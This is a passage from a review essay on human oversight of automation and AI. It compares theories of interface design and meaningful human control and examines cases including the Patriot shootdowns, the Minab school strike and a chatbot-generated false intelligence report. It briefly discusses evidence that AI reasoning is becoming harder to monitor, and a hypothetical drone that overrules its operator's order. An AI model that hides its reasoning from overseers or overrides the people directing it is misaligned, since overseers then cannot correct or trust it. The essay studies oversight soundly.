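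That source may become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests of new models, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

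If models come to write out less of their reasoning, that cue will no longer be "available" to overseers, in Gaube and colleagues' sense, and a better display cannot restore it. Nothing would alert overseers to the loss, because a short explanation of a hard decision looks much like a short explanation of an easy one. Independent records of the agent's actions would then become more valuable. They can show that the agent deleted a file, but the overseer has to work out why and whether it is likely to do so again.

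## What do rival accounts say the view leaves out?

If an overseer cannot work out why an agent deleted a file, a designer who takes the information-processing view would probably supply a more detailed log. Researchers in several rival schools think this remedy is wrong to focus on the messages that reach one person. They would start with the work itself, with the person and machine as one system, or with how the two respond to each other over time.

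### The constraints of the work

Ecological psychology studies people together with their surroundings and explains much of what they do by the constraints of those surroundings. James Gibson, the American psychologist most closely associated with it, thought his colleagues had underestimated how much people can see directly. Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres a second on a lorry that is 2.5 metres wide and 40 metres ahead. The lorry takes up about 3.6 degrees of the driver's view, and that angle is growing by about 0.9 degrees a second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives four seconds to impact. A collision-warning device reaches the same answer by measuring distance and speed, but the driver can get it from the growing image alone.

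Gibson also described a "field of safe travel", the area ahead into which a driver can steer without hitting anything, as van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*. Drivers steer to stay inside this field, which changes shape as other cars move. On Gibson's account, a model that includes the driver's attention and memory but not the road leaves out much of what controls the car.

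Control-room operators cannot see energy or coolant the way a driver sees the road. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out to design displays that would show operators these things more directly. Rasmussen had modelled the operator as a data processor in 1974. He had also reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, and found that people made the errors behind them when they faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, and perhaps could not have. Designers who work out what operators need for a chosen set of events can't prepare them for one that nobody thought of, such as the landslide during the search for the hiker.

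Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from constraints, the relationships that hold as long as the plant is working properly. If 10 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 8 flow out, the volume must rise by 2 litres a second. If it rises by only 1, the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong. If a display shows this balance as a shape that looks distorted when the figures don't agree, operators will be able to see the leak even if nobody foresaw it. The operators at the Milford Haven refinery had no overview of this kind.

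To find the constraints, the designer describes the plant at five levels, called an abstraction hierarchy. For the cooling system it might look like this:

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping the plant cool enough to run safely |
| Abstract function | The balance of mass and energy |
| General function | Pumping, circulating and removing heat |
| Physical function | What each pump and valve can do, and how they connect |
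| Physical form | Where each part is and what it looks like |

An operator who sees that the energy doesn't balance can move down the levels to find which pump or valve might be responsible, or move up from a closed valve to see why it matters.

The display should also suit the three ways Rasmussen says people control a process. For skilled movements, operators should be able to act directly on objects on the screen. For responses to familiar cues, each cue should correspond to one state of the plant. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, operators judged the amount of cooling water by the level in one vessel. This usually worked, but it failed when the water began to boil, and the operators concluded there was plenty of water where there was mostly steam. For reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the display should show the whole hierarchy, so that operators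 don't have to keep a network of causes in their heads.

Leaving information out can do harm because people rely heavily on what they can see. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which people used a diagram to judge how likely various faults were. Both technical experts and novices tended to ignore the kinds of fault that the experimenters had left out of the diagram. In another experiment, on management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. This counts against Sheridan and Hennessy's ideal of showing only what suits the decision at hand, since operators may not notice that anything is missing.

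### Ecological displays in a reactor simulator

In the first experiment on the approach, people watched a simulated system of two reservoirs for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then said what state it was in. One display showed only the component settings and the variables they were meant to control. The other added quantities from the higher levels of the hierarchy. People diagnosed faults better with the fuller display, but mainly if they already knew the theory behind the system.

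Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, ran a more realistic test. Six licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor identical to their own. They used three kinds of display:

- a computer version of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version with small trend graphs and some other graphics
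- an ecological display of the turbine side of the plant

Each crew used every display in two scenarios, one that the plant's procedures covered and one that they didn't. An expert scored how closely the operators followed solutions that specialists had written in advance. The expert scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

The ecological display had a clear advantage in only one of the four combinations, which was monitoring before the first alarm when no procedure covered the problem. In the other three, the displays made little difference. A pattern this strong would occur by chance about one time in fifty if the displays had no such effect (F(2, 9) = 6.08). After Lau and colleagues adjusted for workload, the pattern accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores.

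Noticing trouble before an alarm sounds gives the operator a longer time budget, and Vicente and Rasmussen designed the method to make this possible. But their theory implied that operators would also handle unfamiliar problems better after the alarm, and Lau and colleagues found no sign of this. The crews had only about seven hours of training and presumably knew the traditional layout from work, which may have hidden some of the benefit. With only six turbine operators, the experiment could also easily have missed moderate differences.

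These results pose little challenge to the information-processing view. Vicente and Rasmussen use a theory of how people process information to decide what form the display should take, and they criticise earlier theories of graphical interfaces for lacking one. Their method adds an analysis of the work to the older analysis of the operator. Gibson's psychology is harder to reconcile with Wickens's stages, because Gibson denied that people must infer what they see from incomplete sensory data. But designers can use an ecological display without settling that dispute.

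Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the method has practical limits. Sensors are noisy and cannot measure everything, and designers can display only the constraints they know. For example, an AI agent that keeps a company's accounts must keep debits equal to credits, and a display could show when they differ. But it would not reveal a payment to the wrong supplier, because the debits and credits would still match. Nobody has an equivalent of the conservation of mass for the language model inside the agent, so designers have no such constraint to display.

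Another difficulty is that people control a system over several timescales. A pilot keeps the aircraft stable from second to second, follows a path over minutes and manages fuel over hours. Van Paassen's group found that ecological displays for vehicles had generally supported only one of these tasks, and that designers had yet to combine them.

### One system that has to stay in control

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treated the person and machine together as one system. Their paper *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983) contrasts this approach with older work that dealt mainly with the physical and physiological sides of people using machines. Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work* counts the "joint cognitive system" among the fundamental ideas of this tradition. The term means people and machines that together keep a process under control.

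Proponents of rival accounts object that the information-processing view separates the operator from the machine and then studies the messages between them. Suppose the operator reads every gauge correctly and the automatic controller follows its program exactly, but each corrects for the other's actions, and the coolant level swings up and down. Together they have lost control of the level, even though neither has failed as an information processor. An engineer who tests them separately might never see the problem.

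Hollnagel also treated control as a matter of degree, with four modes. In scrambled control, people choose their next action almost at random. In opportunistic control, they respond to whatever is most noticeable. In tactical control they follow a known procedure, and in strategic control they look further ahead and weigh wider goals. During the alarm flood, the operators at Milford Haven could hardly have been in strategic control, although they were at the controls. These distinctions add something useful to the idea of human control, because a rule that only requires a person to have authority would treat all four modes alike.

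Much of the evidence in this tradition comes from accidents and studies of people at work. It is realistic, but it seldom shows what would have happened with a different design. It is also hard to turn into instructions for a designer. To close that gap, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew 14 rules of thumb from a review of 120 articles. They group the rules under five things that people and machines need to do together:

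| Joint task | What the designer should provide |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals that people can tell apart, and patterns that make anomalies stand out |
| Making sense of them | Current data beside past values and expectations, in as much complexity as the situation has |
| Adapting | No more forceful interruptions than necessary, full control for people when they want it, and freedom to do more or less of the work themselves |
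| Shifting perspective | Overview and detail together, and easy movement between views |
| Coordinating | The machine's general logic, its reasons in this case, its current mode, its likely next actions, and signs that it has misread the world |

Most of these are requirements for displays, and several resemble the levels of transparency that Chen and colleagues had already proposed, but the rules on adapting go further. Jalaeian and colleagues rank technology by how strongly it intervenes in a person's work. The ranking starts at doing nothing and rises through displaying, highlighting, recommending and interrupting to blocking the work or taking over. Software that filters out what it classes as irrelevant ranks with software that recommends, because both impose a judgment. The search software that hid the photographs of the landslide would therefore count as fairly assertive, although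 it might not seem to decide anything on the ten-step scale of automation.

Another of their rules is that people must have the time as well as the means to take part in the machine's work. Otherwise an organisation may hold them responsible for actions they could not have controlled. They also want people to be able to take full control, and cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while pilots tried to raise it. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. Boeing had not described the software in the first crew's manual, so missing information may explain part of that crash. But the second crew flew after Boeing had issued a warning. According to the investigators' preliminary report, that crew cut power to the motor the software was using, then could not move the backup control by hand.

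Jalaeian and colleagues revised their rules twice. Eight practitioners used the first version to assess five designs, and then 13 others each rated two technologies and commented on the wording. These studies tested whether designers can understand and apply the rules. They did not test whether machines that follow the rules are easier to control, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests in practice.

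### What each party needs from the other

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw developed a more specific method, coactive design, for people and robots that depend on each other. Each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. In the valley search, this would give requirements on both sides:

| | What the operator needs from drone 3 | What drone 3 needs from the operator |
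|---|---|---|
| Observe | Its charge, position and current task | Whether the operator has seen its proposal to turn back |
| Predict | When it will turn back if nobody answers | How soon an answer is likely |
| Direct | A command to finish the strip | A way to ask whether a warm shape is a person |

To find these requirements, the designer breaks the task into steps and asks who can do each step alone, who can do it with help and who could help. The drone can find warm shapes but sometimes mistakes a sun-warmed rock for a person. The operator can usually tell the difference but cannot watch the whole valley. A designer following the Fitts list would give detection to the drone and decisions to the operator, and may overlook how each can help the other with the same step. With coactive design, the drone would show the shape with its surroundings, and the operator could send the drone back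 for a second look.

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness cover most of what the operator must observe and predict, but not the operator's ability to direct the machine. An operator may see that drone 3 is about to fly home and know exactly when it will leave, but have no command to stop it. Johnson and Bradshaw would count this as a design fault even if the display were perfect.

Johnson's team used the method for its entry in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, and came second in the 2015 finals. The method can evidently contribute to a good system, but the result doesn't show how much it helped, because the teams also differed in their programmers, practice and luck.

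Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare supervision with teaming for systems that use large pre-trained models, mainly in defence. In supervision, which they call negative control, a person watches a machine whose tasks are largely fixed in advance and corrects it when something goes wrong. They use the term positive control for teaming, where the person contributes throughout and the team changes who does what as the situation changes. People who let coding agents run but often interrupt with new instructions already work partly this way.

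Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision suits these models badly because they produce more output than people can check in time, and because they behave so unpredictably that a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. They also argue that fixed roles fail when conditions change, and that designers tend to plan for technical faults rather than for situations that call for legal or moral judgment, such as when a system is working well but should not be used.

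For teaming, they set four requirements:

- Person and machine need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- They need to communicate in both directions.
- They need to be able to commit to an action, so that a departure from it is a sign of a fault or an attack.
- They need conventions, which may develop as they work together.

Tsamados and colleagues consider the shared understanding that teaming needs arguably the hardest requirement for these models, because people cannot easily interpret or predict them. Largely the same properties make the models hard to supervise. Teaming may work better than supervision when a model behaves unpredictably, since a person who is already involved should notice a problem sooner than one who only watches, but it doesn't remove the cause. Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervision could again become the main approach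 if AI systems became more predictable.

They also admit that evidence from real work is scarce, citing a review of 76 experiments on teaming, most of them done in laboratories with simulated tasks. Researchers have mainly studied whether the team performs well, not whether the person controls it. Even on performance, the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI gives teaming only mixed support. A team that performs well might also make it harder to say who should answer for its mistakes.

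### Decisions that information does not settle

The relational view takes the person and machine together as the unit of analysis and focuses on how each responds to the other over time. Erin Chiou and John D. Lee proposed it in 2021 in a review of research on trust in automation. Lee and See had earlier recommended trust that matches what the machine can do. Chiou and Lee now argued that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which person and machine influence each other. They drew attention to the situation in which person and machine meet, the signs they give each other, the sequence of their exchanges and the strategies they adopt.

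For example, suppose drone 3 reliably turns back at 30% charge and the operator understands why, so the operator's trust is well calibrated. But whenever the operator asks for two more minutes, the drone refuses without taking the reason into account. After a few refusals, the operator may stop asking, even when the drone would have agreed. Neither a measure of trust taken on the first day nor a test of what the operator knows would detect this.

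Chiou continued the argument with Jessica Lee in the NATO paper that defines the information-processing view. They point out that in complex work, people and machines often have different information, much stays uncertain, and someone may have to make a hard decision whatever information they receive. They add that too much information can tire people and lead them to hand both the work and their sense of responsibility to the machine.

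Suppose two people are now missing in the valley, an injured adult whose position is roughly known and a child who could be anywhere. One drone has enough charge for one more flight. Better maps may improve the odds, but the operator must still judge whether a good chance of finding the adult matters more than a poor chance of finding the child. An operator who has studied twenty probability maps may simply accept the route the drone proposes.

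This example combines three problems, and the information-processing view can deal with some of them. Its proponents have always warned about overload, and signal detection theory deals with uncertain evidence. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Kirlik writes from an ecological standpoint but makes the compatible point that an uncertain environment limits how accurate anyone's judgments can be.

The conflict of values is different, because more information about the valley won't resolve it. The formula for the best alarm threshold requires a ratio for how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and somebody has to supply that ratio. The disagreement in the search for the two missing people is about this kind of ratio. The theory shows what follows from the operator's values, but not what those values should be.

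There is limited evidence that extra information makes people offload judgment. Chiou and Lee argue for it from the general limits of human reasoning and do not report an experiment. The convoy study gives some support, since showing participants the age of the information increased automation bias. But they may have relied on the automation because they were unsure what the ages meant, not because they wanted to pass on responsibility.

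Chiou and Lee want designers to build responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They propose five criteria for a machine:

- Ability: it has the information, time and equipment that its task requires, and reports promptly when it does not.
- Human-centred: it anticipates the person's needs and preferences, and acts when the person has missed a relevant signal.
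- Collaboration: the division of work is clear, and the machine takes the initiative when that is appropriate.
- Contextualization: it monitors and interprets changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities.
- Prioritization: it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with the person's own.

Prioritization can conflict with human control. If the operator orders drone 3 to finish the strip, and it flies home because the commander needs it tomorrow, the operator has lost control of it, though the commander may have gained control. A machine could therefore score well on responsivity while overruling its operator. Whether that is desirable depends on which person should be in control, which the criteria don't specify.

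The instrument for measuring responsivity was still preliminary when Chiou and Lee described it. Their team had listed 15 issues that can affect trust and grouped them under the five criteria. They had then searched for studies that supported or contradicted the list, found 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. They reported substantial support for each criterion and no gaps, although some issues had much more support than others. But they had yet to write the scoring rubric or test it on people. Studies in favour of qualities as broad as ability and collaboration are easy to find. A useful instrument would have to predict which machines people can work with and direct, and a literature search can't show whether this one does.

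### Facts and scope

The rival accounts reject less of the information-processing view than their criticism might suggest. Chiou and Lee accept that operators need the right information at the right time, and Vicente and Rasmussen design displays to suit the limits of human processing. Some of the criticism is unfair to the older work. Craik's gunner was part of a closed loop, and Kirlik notes that engineers were modelling people and physical equipment as parts of one such loop soon after the Second World War.

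The older view also makes predictions that its rivals often cannot match. Queueing theory predicts how many decisions will come too late, and signal detection theory predicts how many alarms will be false. By contrast, the buyer of an AI system cannot yet calculate how much responsivity it needs. Kirlik, who shares the rivals' wish to study people in their environment, argues that without formal models, researchers often can't know when a solution that worked once will work again, so they have to solve each problem almost from scratch. Even precise predictions can be irrelevant, however, as fan-out is when the question is who directs the robots.

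Many of the disagreements are about scope. An engineer choosing an alarm sound for a known fault can study the operator alone, but a firm that wants its staff to oversee agents for years also has to consider how the staff and the agents will adapt to each other. The information-processing view works best when designers know the task, the relevant facts and the operator's goals in advance. Rival accounts mostly address work in which designers don't know at least one of these, so both kinds of account can be right about different jobs.

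Other disagreements are about fact, including those over levels of automation and over how much ecological displays help. The reactor study only partly answers the question about displays. Experimenters could also test whether extra information makes people offload judgment, by varying how much participants see before a hard choice and measuring how often they accept the machine's proposal and how responsible they feel for the result.

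Testing whether responsivity adds to control would require an experiment that keeps the information constant. Two groups could supervise the same drones with the same displays and warnings. One group's drones would obey a fixed set of commands. The other group's would also revise their plans when the operator gave a reason. After an event that nobody had planned for, the experimenters could compare how often each group got the drones to do what it wanted. If the second group did better, the difference could not come from the information on the displays. If the groups did equally well, designers would have less reason to give up the simpler account.

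## Does informing operators in time give them meaningful human control?

Without such an experiment, there are two other ways to test whether timely information is enough. One is to check whether information can satisfy each condition that leading accounts of meaningful human control set. The other is to examine military operations that went wrong while people were in charge, and work out whether those people lacked information or something else.

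### The conditions for control

Boardman and Butcher defined human control as timely and informed choice and divided it into six factors. Boardman and McNeish stress that each factor is a matter of degree. The last column of this table lists what designers can do about each factor if they may change only the information the operator receives.

| Factor | What it covers | What information alone can do |
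|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action the person can choose | Reveal options, but not create them |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the person has the means to change its behaviour, in real time or by setting limits beforehand | Show where the controls are |
| Time | Whether the person can take in the information, decide and act | Lengthen the time budget with an earlier warning |
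| Understanding of the situation | Whether the person's picture is accurate enough for an informed choice | Supply most of it |
| Understanding of the system | Its state, the quality of its data and the reasons for its recommendations | Supply most of it, if the designers understand the system themselves |
| Prediction | How the system will behave in different circumstances | Help, if the system behaves regularly |

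Designers of displays and alarms have long worked on the last four factors. Freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system depend on what the machine and the organisation allow the person to do.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) instead starts from moral responsibility and sets two necessary conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Tracing requires that the system's actions can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

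Suppose a guard orders a robot to keep people out of a fuel depot because they might start a fire. A fire breaks out anyway, and the robot blocks the firefighters. The robot has failed to track the guard's reason for the order, even if the guard sees everything on a screen. A guard who could override the robot might make up for this, but seeing the problem would not be enough. A better robot would let the firefighters in even if the guard was asleep. Tracking therefore depends mainly on how the machine responds, and a system can meet the tracking condition when nobody is watching.

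*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* bases its idea of control on "guidance control", which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in the debate about free will. One of their examples is a learner who turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go another way, the instructor would have turned the car right anyway. She is still responsible for the turn because she steered the car for her own reasons.

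On this view, people can have control without having an alternative, whereas Boardman and Butcher count freedom of choice as part of control. The difference matters when an officer approves a strike that a superior would have ordered anyway, because the officer may be responsible for the approval but cannot prevent the strike. This arrangement could be acceptable if the purpose of human control is to identify who is answerable, but not if it is to prevent harm.

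Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale that arranges people by how close they are to the machine's operation. A driver's reasons for using an automated car are close, and society's reasons for having traffic laws are further away. If the driver is late and the car will not exceed the speed limit, it tracks the legislators' reasons and not the driver's. Responsivity raised the same problem, because a drone can respond well to its commander while overruling its operator.

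### What information leaves out

Consider a benefits officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations to stop payments to families. She has an hour for each case and a clear account of the system's reasons, and she can see that it has confused one family with another. On the information-processing view she is well placed, yet she may lack four other things:

- Authority: only her manager can restore a payment.
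- A workable alternative: she may reject the recommendation, but the family then gets nothing until a new assessment in six months.
- Power to stop the system: she can correct this case, but not halt the program that is making the same mistake in a thousand others.
- Fair responsibility: her name is on every letter, including those she had no means of changing.

Better information would alert the officer to these problems sooner but wouldn't solve them. A defender of the information-processing view could suggest sending the information to the manager, who can act on it. This is a good remedy, and it fits the view, which never required that the information go to the person at the screen. But to apply it, the designer must first find out who has the power to do what, and a study of the officer's attention and memory won't reveal that.

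People may also fail to act when they have both the information and the power to do so. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes what the Navy's investigators found. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff saw friendly tracks where the crew had identified an enemy missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the group's battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

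The investigators wrote that the cruiser's captain had "low situational awareness", according to The Washington Times (2025). That may be true, but it does not explain why officers who had heard about the radio call gave no order. Inferring low situational awareness from their inaction, and then using it to explain that inaction, would be the circular reasoning that Flach warned about.

### Moral crumple zones

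Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of the cases in her 2019 paper on the subject is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck while driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in the car. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found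 no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver knew that her job was to watch the road, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. In the loose sense of tracing, the outcome is easy to trace to her. It is less clear whether her share of the blame matches her share of the control, since other people had chosen the software, the brakes and the staffing.

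van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, attribute moral crumple zones to designs that give the person too little time and situation awareness. Designers can correct that kind of fault with better warnings. The benefits officer has enough of both, however, and would still take the blame. More information might even make her position worse, since her employer could point to the log and say that she had known.

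### Information loops and control loops

Organisations often say that people like the benefits officer are "in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this phrase confuses two kinds of loop. In an information loop, a person receives news but isn't normally expected to act on it, as when friends keep someone in the loop. In a control loop, like the one in Sheridan's diagrams of supervisory control, information comes from sensors and instructions go back to whatever carries them out. A company can give its staff an information loop and let customers imagine that the staff have a control loop, a practice Wilson and colleagues compare to greenwashing.

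Under the EU's data protection rules, certain rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid them by adding a person who changes nothing. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that producing a computed credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Wilson and colleagues claim that AI decision-making systems have no return path, so it is always wrong to describe them as having a loop. This claim is too strong, because when a coding agent waits for approval, the user's answer determines whether the command runs. The useful question is whether the person's answer changes what happens. An organisation can check this by refusing a sample of recommendations and tracking what the system does next.

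### Control before use

An operator may also exercise control before a moral problem arises. Van Diggelen's team calls this prior control and distinguishes it from realtime control, which people exercise when the problem arises. People exercising prior control have time to think but know less about the circumstances, while those exercising realtime control can in principle know all the circumstances but may have no time to think about them. In some operations, then, people never have both the right information and enough time to use it.

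Naval weapons differ in how much their crews decide in advance. When a crew launches a guided torpedo at a ship, they have already made the moral decision, and the torpedo carries it out minutes later. A mine programmed to explode at a certain acoustic signature may not detonate for weeks, and the crew that laid it chose a type of ship without seeing the one it will hit. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any threat must itself determine what counts as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that the boundary between carrying out a human decision and making one isn't clear, and that experts have to judge each case. They recommend that people make as many moral decisions as they can beforehand and keep real-time control for last-minute changes.

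One policy that Calvert reviews is "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box. For the mine, the box might be a strait that is closed to civilian ships for 48 hours. Whoever sets the box needs to know the shipping schedules. If the authorities reopen the strait a day early, the box is out of date, and someone needs to know this and be able to disarm the mine.

Making decisions in advance also spreads control over many people. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war and ending with the strike. The information-processing view usually models one operator at one console, who may be responsible for only the last of these stages.

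### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its operators lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

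The Patriot's crew believed that the aircraft was a missile heading for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They were free to hold fire, though doing so against a real missile could have killed them. Their training had covered generic threats, but not those specific to Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

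On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in its automatic mode and fired at once, though nobody had ordered it to. The officer had power over the weapon but used it without realising what it would do, so the shot is hard to trace to anyone who understood at the time that they were firing.

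The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The board calculated that batteries could have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so, as with the rare faults and false alarms discussed earlier, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. It recommended better aircraft identification and more involvement and control for operators.

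### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, although counts vary. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The missiles therefore apparently went where the planners had sent them. The US government rejects the mission's findings.

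Outdated data is the likely cause of the strike on the Iranian school. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that officers of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, worked out the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2013 the school building and the base were part of one compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school.

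In 2019 an American analyst recorded that the site had changed, but in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database. The analyst had no power to change the target list, and the people who did were unaware that the site had changed.

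Those people did know they were working from old records. According to a CNN investigation summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the targeting platform warned that intelligence on Iranian targets needed rechecking, and senior commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. Much of the data behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached all the fixed sites.

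The role of artificial intelligence is unsettled. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up target processing. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch old or conflicting intelligence. The officials had no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned or chosen the target by itself. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data. In March, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others with knowledge of the campaign blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because people who stop checking intelligence when they assume software will do it are making a human error that the software encouraged. But the Pentagon said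 in September that its investigation was still going on, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, and it had published no findings to test these accounts against.

The number of targets would have made checking difficult in any case. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. If checking a target properly took one person an hour, a team of ten working ten hours a day would need ten days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 100 days. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later added a few back. Commanders could have hit fewer targets or started later, so the shortage of time was partly their choice.

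### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published in September, describes a case that ended better. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

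An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that the analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting. The report was false, but it would have scored well by the usual measures of a display because it was clear, relevant and on time.

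The officials who stopped the operation had the authority to do so and just enough time, and waiting was a workable alternative. But they had lacked any sign of how the claim had arisen. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is not known which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing to board. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. One of CNN's sources said that this was not the only such error since the tools spread through the intelligence agencies. Others worried that AI pressures analysts to publish faster and that younger analysts question it too little, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

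The information failed in different ways in the four incidents:

| Incident | Missing | Wrong | Late | Present and unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The aircraft's electronic reply and the wider air picture | Its classification as a missile | The probable reclassification | None reported |
| Hornet, 2003 | The fact that "ready" meant automatic fire | The ballistic missile | None reported | None reported |
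| Minab, 2026 | The 2019 note, which never reached the target database | The school's listing as a military site | None reported | Warnings that records were out of date |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The chatbot's part in the report | The cargo | The discovery of the error, just before the boarding | The original intelligence, until someone checked it |

Wrong information played a part in every case, which supports those who prioritize information. Minab was the only case in which people with the power to wait reportedly had a warning in time and went ahead anyway.

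### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

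The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons, and of some less autonomous ones, to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's mandate for the talks that ended in 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Even complete agreement would therefore have produced a text for states to build on rather than a treaty.

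The customary law of war already requires every army to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, as Human Rights Watch points out in its account of Minab. Armies must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

| Rules | Duties that concern information | Duties that concern power to act |
|---|---|---|
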